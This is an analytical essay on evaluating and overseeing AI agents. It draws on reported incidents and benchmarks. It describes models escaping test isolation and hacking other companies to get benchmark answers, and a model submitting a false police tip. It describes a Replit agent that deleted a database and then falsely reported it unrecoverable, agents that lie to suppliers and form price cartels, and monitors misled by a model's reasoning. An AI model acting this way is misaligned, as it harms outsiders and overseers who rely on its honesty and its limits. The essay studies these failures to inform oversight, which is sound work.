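Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Most people would not need a separate rule to see that inventing a witness in a murder case is wrong.

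Haiku 4.5 would almost certainly never meet a threshold for advanced cyber capability. Mythos prompted the US review, and Haiku 4.5 was not Anthropic's most capable model even when it came out in October 2025. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much. Filling in a public form takes no hacking skill, so even the most thorough cyber test of Haiku 4.5 would have shown nothing about the risk of a false tip.

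A propensity evaluation might have revealed it, but only if it had included the right scenario. Anthropic did test Haiku 4.5 on scenarios in which a model could, for example, frame someone for financial crimes. According to a passage of the model's system card quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5's responses so often identified the scenarios as tests that Anthropic didn't trust the results. A more mundane evaluation, such as fifty ordinary web forms of which three should be left alone, would be harder to recognize as a test and closer to what Haiku 4.5 was doing that night.

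The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the report. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 11 days. California's deadline wouldn't have applied, because the tip injured nobody and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Better monitoring would have made a much bigger difference. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

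### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on several of its own models with reduced safeguards. It had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models got around this isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the models were trying to get the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on.

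A cyber capability test would have given useful warning here, because the models' success depended on real hacking skill. Experts cited by Platformer thought it pointed to OpenAI's "critical" threshold. But such a test doesn't show whether a model that can break into a company would do so to cheat on an exam.

Given the incident, it would also make sense for developers to run a propensity evaluation in a simulator before they run a hacking test with the safeguards removed. The hacking test is safe only if the model sticks to its target or the isolation holds. The simulator carries less risk because the model's actions never reach a real system.

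The main model was capable enough to attack another company, but a review before release could easily have missed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Officials running the US federal review reportedly want to see models close to launch, which would exclude such a prototype.

Besides the two-week pause in training described earlier, OpenAI had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold in August, along with many research projects that didn't yet meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

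### What each kind of check could have found

| Check | British test | False police tip | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability test | Mythos 5 can write malicious code and plan an attack | Nothing relevant | The models can break out of isolation and into a company |
| Propensity evaluation | Mythos 5 will attack an uninvolved person to finish a task | Haiku 4.5 will invent evidence to complete a form | The models will break rules to get a better result |
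| Incident reporting | Other testers learn to limit internet access | Other developers learn to check for unwanted form submissions | Other developers search their own records for break-ins |
| Checks on internal use | Not relevant, because the tester was a government body | Nobody was watching closely enough to notice the tip | A prototype outside any release review could reach other companies |

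Incident reporting proved useful within days. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported, and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic missed one set of records in that review, and when it checked them in August, it found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic might not have found any of these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

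Reports can also improve propensity evaluations. Anthropic admits that it saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real world, but it has now added one. The next incident may involve something no one has thought to test, so developers will need to keep learning from each other's failures.

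### Whether the incidents reflect ordinary use

There are strong reasons not to read too much into the hacking incidents. The testers had removed safeguards, told the models to hack something and, in the British case, deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI stresses that the public can't buy the models in that configuration, and in August it saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic calculates that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July.

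Severe cases also seem to be rare. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other incidents as serious. The search used AI and could have missed some incidents, and many of the transcripts probably came from models without internet access. But if agents in Anthropic's records often broke into other companies' systems, a search this large should have found more cases.

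Some customers also get models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that it lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. The difference matters for those partners, but not for a company that uses a public model to pay invoices.

Anthropic's October report is more relevant to such a company. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web search, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything. In most cases the model couldn't finish the task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented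 some of these failures, but it accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day.

Cyber filters also offer little protection in such cases, because a filter that looks for malicious code would not normally stop an ordinary message to the police.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using it more widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while the company was monitoring this wider use. Long-running tasks were hard to test properly in a day. OODA Loop's *What Happened*, an account highly critical of OpenAI, reports that some of that company's models set up a message board during training and shared ways to hack and cheat, although they were not in a cyber evaluation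 at the time.

The objection holds for the severity of the hacking incidents, since an agent with safeguards in place and an ordinary task is much less likely to attack another company. But the same underlying tendency may still lead it to work around a restriction to finish the job.

### Loss of control and the developer's own use of its models

None of the three incidents was a complete loss of control. The British testers stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so they could still shut the agents down, but they could not reliably direct them. Reviewers who waited for a model that nobody could switch off would act too late.

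The EU Code already requires loss of control to be assessed, and reviewers elsewhere could test for its early signs. They could check whether an agent stays within its task and stops when told to, and whether it tries to hide what it has done. Mythos 5 would have done badly on all three checks, since it left its task to target strangers, sometimes ignored a prohibition, and edited its posts when someone challenged it.

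The White House accord's rule against unintended access covers the attack on Hugging Face and probably the malicious code. It doesn't obviously cover the false tip, because the tip was sent through a public form that anyone may use. A review category for loss of control should therefore include unauthorised actions that don't involve a break-in.

Reviews should cover developers' internal use of their models separately, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the danger that an AI with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A company can't rule this out by testing a model only just before it goes on sale.

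A reviewer could first examine the permissions agents have inside the company, then test whether the company's monitoring works. The test matters because an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Some of the monitors Anthropic tested read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the malicious software package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

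How long a company takes to notice an unwanted action would be a useful measure. AISI took about three days, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, and its January break-in went undiscovered for more than six months. Reviewers could measure this without waiting for a real incident by having an agent take a harmless but forbidden action and timing how long the company takes to notice.

Outsiders can already do some of this work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's incidents. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic invited METR in after the incidents had happened, but a regular review would need similar access before anything went wrong.

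## Agents doing office work across a company

The agents that attacked a software project and sent the police a false tip did things nobody had asked for, but an agent can also cause harm by getting its assigned job wrong without anyone noticing. Companies have many such jobs to give agents. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and drafting summaries in people's email.

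### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete whole pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index* that they got most of the work by buying finished jobs from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The index has 240 projects, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

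The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to keep them out of models' training data.

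In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Failures like these waste time, but they pose fairly little risk to a company because anyone who opens the file will notice them.

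Within eight months, the rate rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain probably came from a better set-up. The testers gave the newer models a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second "critic" agent that sent poor work back for revision. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

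The best agent still fails on nearly three in five projects, but that rate may not apply to office work. The index includes a lot of design and video work, and it leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. An agent could do much better on routine paperwork such as invoices, or worse on a job that depends on asking a colleague the right question.

In one of the later findings, the models' success rate on this index did not fall as the time a human needed went up. The models still failed at some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. Managers who plan to start agents on small jobs therefore can't assume that a short task is safe to delegate because the agent has completed a much longer one.

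### GDPval and simulated workdays

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary office work. It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In October 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and that December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9% of tasks.

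Models did well on GDPval, but the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of work. GDPval tests specific tasks that many professions share, such as writing and administration, while their own index tests whole projects. A model may draft a good contract clause long before it can handle a contract from first request to signature.

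In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their rival test covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on it in November 2026. Their choice makes sense for tracking frontier progress, but GDPval's approach is better for a review of everyday harm, because an agent's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in dull work that nobody wants to check.

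The newer ORGWorld benchmark tests whether agents can follow an organisation's rules through a simulated nine-hour workday. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Scores vary so widely that the best model's results are little help in judging the risk at a firm that uses a different one.

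### Epoch's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

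Epoch graded the models' work on the same points it would use to judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. This score is not the share of the work they could take over, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had handed it in, and the models may have earned their points on the easier items. The researchers removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it.

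The November round tested newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capabilities, so a buyer who compared only their general scores would have expected similar results.

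The models' failures in the research tasks would matter in other offices too. They relied on their first attempts, where a careful employee would notice a strange total and try again, and they reused existing ideas. They struggled to pick out the key findings, so a manager might get an accurate memo that buries the point she needed. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to choose between its own draft and a colleague's.

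In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An office agent might similarly report that a fifth of suppliers had ignored a request that it had sent to the wrong addresses.

Epoch tested the agents on only 11 tasks at one demanding research organisation and did not let anyone correct them along the way. Most firms would have somebody check the work before using it, so the results are a better guide to what happens when a firm stops checking.

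### Mistakes that reviewers miss

As agents improve, their mistakes become less obvious. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describes a client called Anna who wanted to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of profit from tax, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she waited a year, the omission could be expensive. A reviewer who only checked whether each statement in the advice was correct would have missed it.

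In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which someone could discover only by opening the 3D model.

Expert reviewers also miss plainly false claims. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found more than 50 invented claims that several human reviewers had missed in papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

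Consultants have made the same kind of mistake in work for a client. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report that it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to write on its welfare compliance system. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department that published the report had caught these errors before publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

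Newer models rarely invent citations. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced for short literature reviews were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) sent the same prompts to recent models and found that invented citations had become rare. This changes what a reviewer has to do. Looking up each reference used to be an easy way to catch careless AI work, but it won't reveal a report that cites real papers for claims they don't support.

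AI can do some of the checking, and it has become very good at finding well-defined errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors automated checkers found in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found around 30%, the best models of February 2026 found about 83%, and in July one model found 99% in papers with a single error each.

AI is a less reliable judge of whether work is good enough overall. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. When it graded newer models, it ranked them in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas humans had passed 6.25%. Voss describes a University of Auckland study in which even the most consistent model gave the same conference paper an identical score across ten repeated reviews only 56.5% of the time.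 Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger, while most of the other weaknesses they retested had faded.

A company could reasonably use AI to check every invoice against its purchase order, but it shouldn't ask the model that wrote a contract to judge the contract's quality.

### Deleted data and leaked files

Some mistakes cause damage before anyone can review them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from plain instructions. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

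If Lemkin had believed the false statement, it might have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating the database an agent can experiment on from the one a business depends on. This protects customers even if the next model is just as prone to mistakes. Replit builds its agent on other developers' models, so in this case the most useful fix came from the company that built the product rather than from a model developer.

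Information can also reach the wrong people inside a company. An assistant that serves every department needs access to many files, and it may answer a salesperson's question with information from personnel files. Business Insider reported in November 2024 that some customers of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that searches a company's documents and email, had found that ordinary employees could use it to read executives' emails and human resources documents.

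These companies had left sensitive files open to too many accounts, and nobody had noticed because few employees would look through thousands of folders. Copilot didn't bypass any access controls, but it made the files easy to find. A tester who examined only the model would have missed this, since the fault was in each customer's permissions. An agent that acts for several departments raises a further problem, because it may have legitimate access to everything. For example, it is allowed to use a salary for payroll but must not mention it when a manager asks for help with a budget. A developer can test whether the agent follows that rule.

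### Who answers for the agent

When an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, the company may not know whom to ask about it, as it would if a clerk had made the mistake. The finance department may have bought the software, the IT department may have set its permissions, and a manager may have approved the result along with many others. Each may have believed that someone else was checking the agent's work.

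Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

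The decision is sensible, and it suggests that customers usually won't have to work out which software supplier to blame. It helps the company much less. Air Canada still had to find out why the chatbot gave that answer, and a firm with an agent in five departments would have to do the same without a clerk to question. It would need a record of what the agent saw and did, and a named person responsible for each kind of decision. Asking the agent is a poor substitute, as Lemkin found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is a fair warning about agents' accounts of their own work. The agents Owen and Bye tested achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had found.

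### Lost skills and too much trust

All these safeguards depend on people who can tell when the agent is wrong. The best-known evidence that such people may lose their skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

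Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4%. The researchers think continuous exposure to AI may have made doctors less attentive when working without it.

An important weakness of the study is that nobody assigned the patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed at the clinics over the same period, such as the workload or the kind of patient who got an unaided examination. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of concentration, which they could perhaps get back faster. For a company, though, either loss would mean that staff do worse than they used to when the agent is down or wrong.

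Evidence from offices is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show which came first. Somebody who was never going to check a summary carefully might also be more inclined to trust it.

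A good experiment would give half of a group of invoice clerks an agent for six months, then ask all of them to find planted errors without it. A developer could hardly do this before release, but a large deployer could do it fairly cheaply and would learn whether it still had anyone able to take over from the agent. New staff should be studied too, because someone who has only ever approved an agent's work may never acquire the skill. Whether companies still hire such people is a separate question about jobs.

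### Twenty undetected errors a month

Suppose a company has one agent that handles invoices, contracts and hiring. It makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and human reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The number left is

10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 20

undetected errors a month, or 240 a year. The figures are invented, but they are not pessimistic.

Some of the 20 errors will stay hidden longer than others. Suppliers will call if they are underpaid but might not if they are overpaid. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects will probably never learn of the mistake, so hiring errors could go on for years even if they are no more common than the others.

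Catching 80% of the errors also takes a lot of work. At one minute per decision, reviewing 10,000 decisions takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for one person. If the company checks only one decision in ten and reviewers still catch 80% of the errors they see, they will find about 8 of the 100 errors.

So far the calculation gives only an average. To know how bad a month could get, the company also needs to know whether the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. If they are, the monthly number of undetected errors will typically differ from the average by about 4.5 (the standard deviation) and will rarely exceed 30.

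With *n* decisions, a probability *p* that any one of them contains an undetected error, and a correlation *ρ* between every pair of decisions, the standard deviation is

√( *n p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*] ).

With *n* at 10,000 and *p* at 0.002, the result is 4.5 if *ρ* is 0 and about 45 if *ρ* is only 0.01. The average is still 20, but the company would have many quiet months and an occasional terrible one. A manager who had watched a few quiet months might decide that the agent no longer needed a reviewer.

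When one agent works for several departments, its errors can be correlated because the same model makes all the decisions. Suppose an update causes it to read European dates in the American order, so that 04/03/2027 becomes 3 April instead of 4 March. It then pays March invoices in April, misses the deadline for cancelling a contract, and tells a new employee to start a month late. If 5% of 10,000 decisions depend on a date like this, the fault adds 500 errors to the usual 100.

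Reviewers may also be worse at catching these errors. They often check one record against another, and here the payment schedule matches the contract database because the agent filled in both. When separate clerks did the work, a conflict with the others' records would have exposed one clerk's misreading. If reviewers catch only 20% of the date errors, 400 get through, on top of the usual 20.

| Situation | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
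|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary month, with a second reviewer who independently catches 80% of what is left | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Ordinary month, with a second reviewer who misses the same things as the first | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Month with the date fault and one reviewer | 600 | 180 | 420 |

The company could catch more errors by having a second reviewer work from the original documents instead of the agent's records. If that reviewer is another copy of the same model, it might also misread the dates.

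### Who should look for these errors

There is a good case for leaving these risks to the companies that use agents. They choose the permissions, decide how many reviewers to keep, and know which mistakes they can tolerate. A firm that loses money through bad payments has a strong reason to fix the problem. Existing law also deals with much of the harm to others, as it did in the Air Canada case, and a client can demand its money back, as Deloitte's did. On this view, a government that tested models for clerical errors would be doing checks that customers should do themselves when deciding what to buy.

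Insurance is supposed to help with losses a firm can't prevent. An insurer can charge more to a company that lets an agent pay bills unsupervised, which gives the company a reason to add a reviewer even if no regulator requires one. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many firms without losses can then cover the claims of the few that have them.

Insurers have been uneasy about AI because a single fault, like the date fault, could cause losses at many companies at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could cover a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses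 at once. An insurer may also have little idea how many of its customers depend on the same model.

The law has gaps too. The rejected job applicant can't sue over a mistake she doesn't know about. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, which should make it easier to claim against a developer. But only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover damage to property used purely for business. A firm with 420 wrong records would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability.

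Epoch, the Center for AI Safety and Surge AI have all tested how models do ordinary work, and none of them develops frontier models. The view that only the developer can test for these errors across all its customers is therefore too strong. These groups mostly lacked time. They generally get a model when everyone else does, so their results arrive after companies have begun to use it.

A developer, or a reviewer with early access, can run the tests before release. OpenAI ran a similar test for unwanted actions, giving GPT-6 Astra and rival models computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, without its usual product safeguards. It found that Astra caused fewer bad outcomes than the others. A test for office errors could use a simulated company with three departments and a few hundred planted traps, including ambiguous dates. It could measure how often the agent makes errors, whether they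 cluster, and whether the agent admits them when asked.

After release, the developer can also look for a pattern in its customers' complaints, as with the misread bank details. But it can't see everything, because many business customers don't let it read their data.

Deployers should therefore remain responsible for permissions, reviewers and staff skills, because testing the model reveals almost nothing about them. The case for a developer's duty is strongest for faults that come from the model itself and reach many customers at once. Each customer could test for the date fault itself, but it would have to repeat the test after every update, and it would have no time to do so if the supplier changed the model overnight.

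## Agents that buy, sell and set prices

An agent that buys or sells can do its job well and still leave outsiders worse off, for example by lying to a supplier or keeping prices high alongside a rival's agent. By comparison, an invoice agent that misreads dates mainly harms the company that uses it. Researchers have studied harm to outsiders by giving agents whole businesses to run, some real and some simulated.

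### Agents with a shop to run

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Anthropic later recalled that its employees had goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added another agent as chief executive. The Decoder reported that discounts then fell by about 80% and the shop started to make money.

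Other real businesses run by AI agents have gone badly, though such failures mainly hurt whoever put up the money. In April 2026, a Gemini agent opened a café in Stockholm with $21,000 from Andon Labs. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). It hired staff and obtained permits, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, perhaps because it lost track of what it had already bought. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test in which models start businesses of their own choosing, lists 15 businesses with 12 sales between them, all running at a loss.

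Agents do much better in simulations, where the worry is how they earn their profits. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that only its final bank balance will count. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately.

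Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones in September:

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct Andon Labs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
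| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

The most profitable model told no lies, so an agent doesn't need to cheat to do well at this task.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

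Opus 5 behaved worse towards its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. The model also broke 11 of its truces, and refunded its customers only $8.54 across six games.

Anthropic's own assessment had found Opus 5 less deceptive than its other recent models, according to TechFeed. Both findings could be right, since a general audit may include few situations in which a model gains by lying.

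Conduct has also improved and then worsened again between releases. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* then found fewer cartels and no deception, along with lower profits. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deceptive negotiating had returned, and that Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A company that approved its sales agent in spring could have found it behaving quite differently by summer if the underlying model had been updated.

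Some models recognise when they are in a game, where bluffing is arguably not dishonest. Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in November, had apparently read the paper describing the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) says the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. But agents can get this judgement wrong, as Mythos 5 did when it treated a real software maintainer as simulated. A sales agent that made the same mistake might lie to a real supplier.

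### Two pricing agents that never talk

The Arena cartels were agreements the models made by writing to each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether agents would keep prices high when they couldn't communicate.

In the main experiment, two agents built on GPT-4 each set the price of one product over 300 successive periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers didn't tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was also an AI. They told it that its top priority was to maximise long-run profit, and said nothing about cooperating with the competitor or avoiding price wars.

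The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher ones, with total profits close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

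Avoiding price wars explains part of the result. When Fish and colleagues rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so other habits probably matter too. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, a response that makes undercutting unattractive.

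GPT-4 is an old model, but the researchers got similar results with GPT-5.2 in 2026. The findings also held when demand varied at random and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Real markets are more complicated, with more sellers, new entrants and customers who remember prices.

Some evidence comes from real markets, although it involves older software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, so limiting the rules to advanced AI might not solve the problem.

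### How the price can rise, with numbers

An example using the experiment's demand formula shows how this can happen. Two shops sell similar drinks that cost them $1 each. They have 100 possible customers a day, some of whom buy nothing if prices are high. Each shop's agent sets one price a day.

| Agent A's price | Agent B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
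| $1.60 | $1.47 | $20.8 | $27.4 |
| $1.60 | $1.60 | $27.2 | $27.2 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.0 | $20.2 |

The competitive price is about $1.47. At that price, neither agent can increase its profit for the day by changing its price alone.

One morning agent A raises its price from $1.47 to $1.60 as an experiment. It earns $1.40 less than usual, and B earns $5.20 more because some of A's customers switch. B can see that A will probably go back to $1.47 if the experiment fails. If B also charges $1.60, it earns only about 20 cents a day less than it would by keeping its old price, and A has a reason to keep its price high. Both then earn $27.20 a day, and either can try another increase.

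By repeating this, they could reach about $1.92, where their combined profit is near its maximum. Each could then gain briefly by undercutting the other. If A dropped to $1.66, it would earn $41.0 that day, about $7 more than by staying at $1.92. But if B responds the next morning and both end up back at $1.47, A would earn over $11 a day less than at $1.92, which would wipe out the gain in a single day. An agent instructed to maximise long-run profit therefore has a good reason to leave its price at $1.92.

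Customers pay 31% more than before and buy about a fifth fewer drinks. Neither agent has attacked anyone, sent a message or disobeyed its owner. Testing the model's cyber abilities or whether it follows instructions would reveal nothing about this.

The agents won't necessarily settle on a high price. B might keep undercutting A, or a third shop might open next door. The example shows only that a price can stay high without an agreement.

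### What competition law can reach

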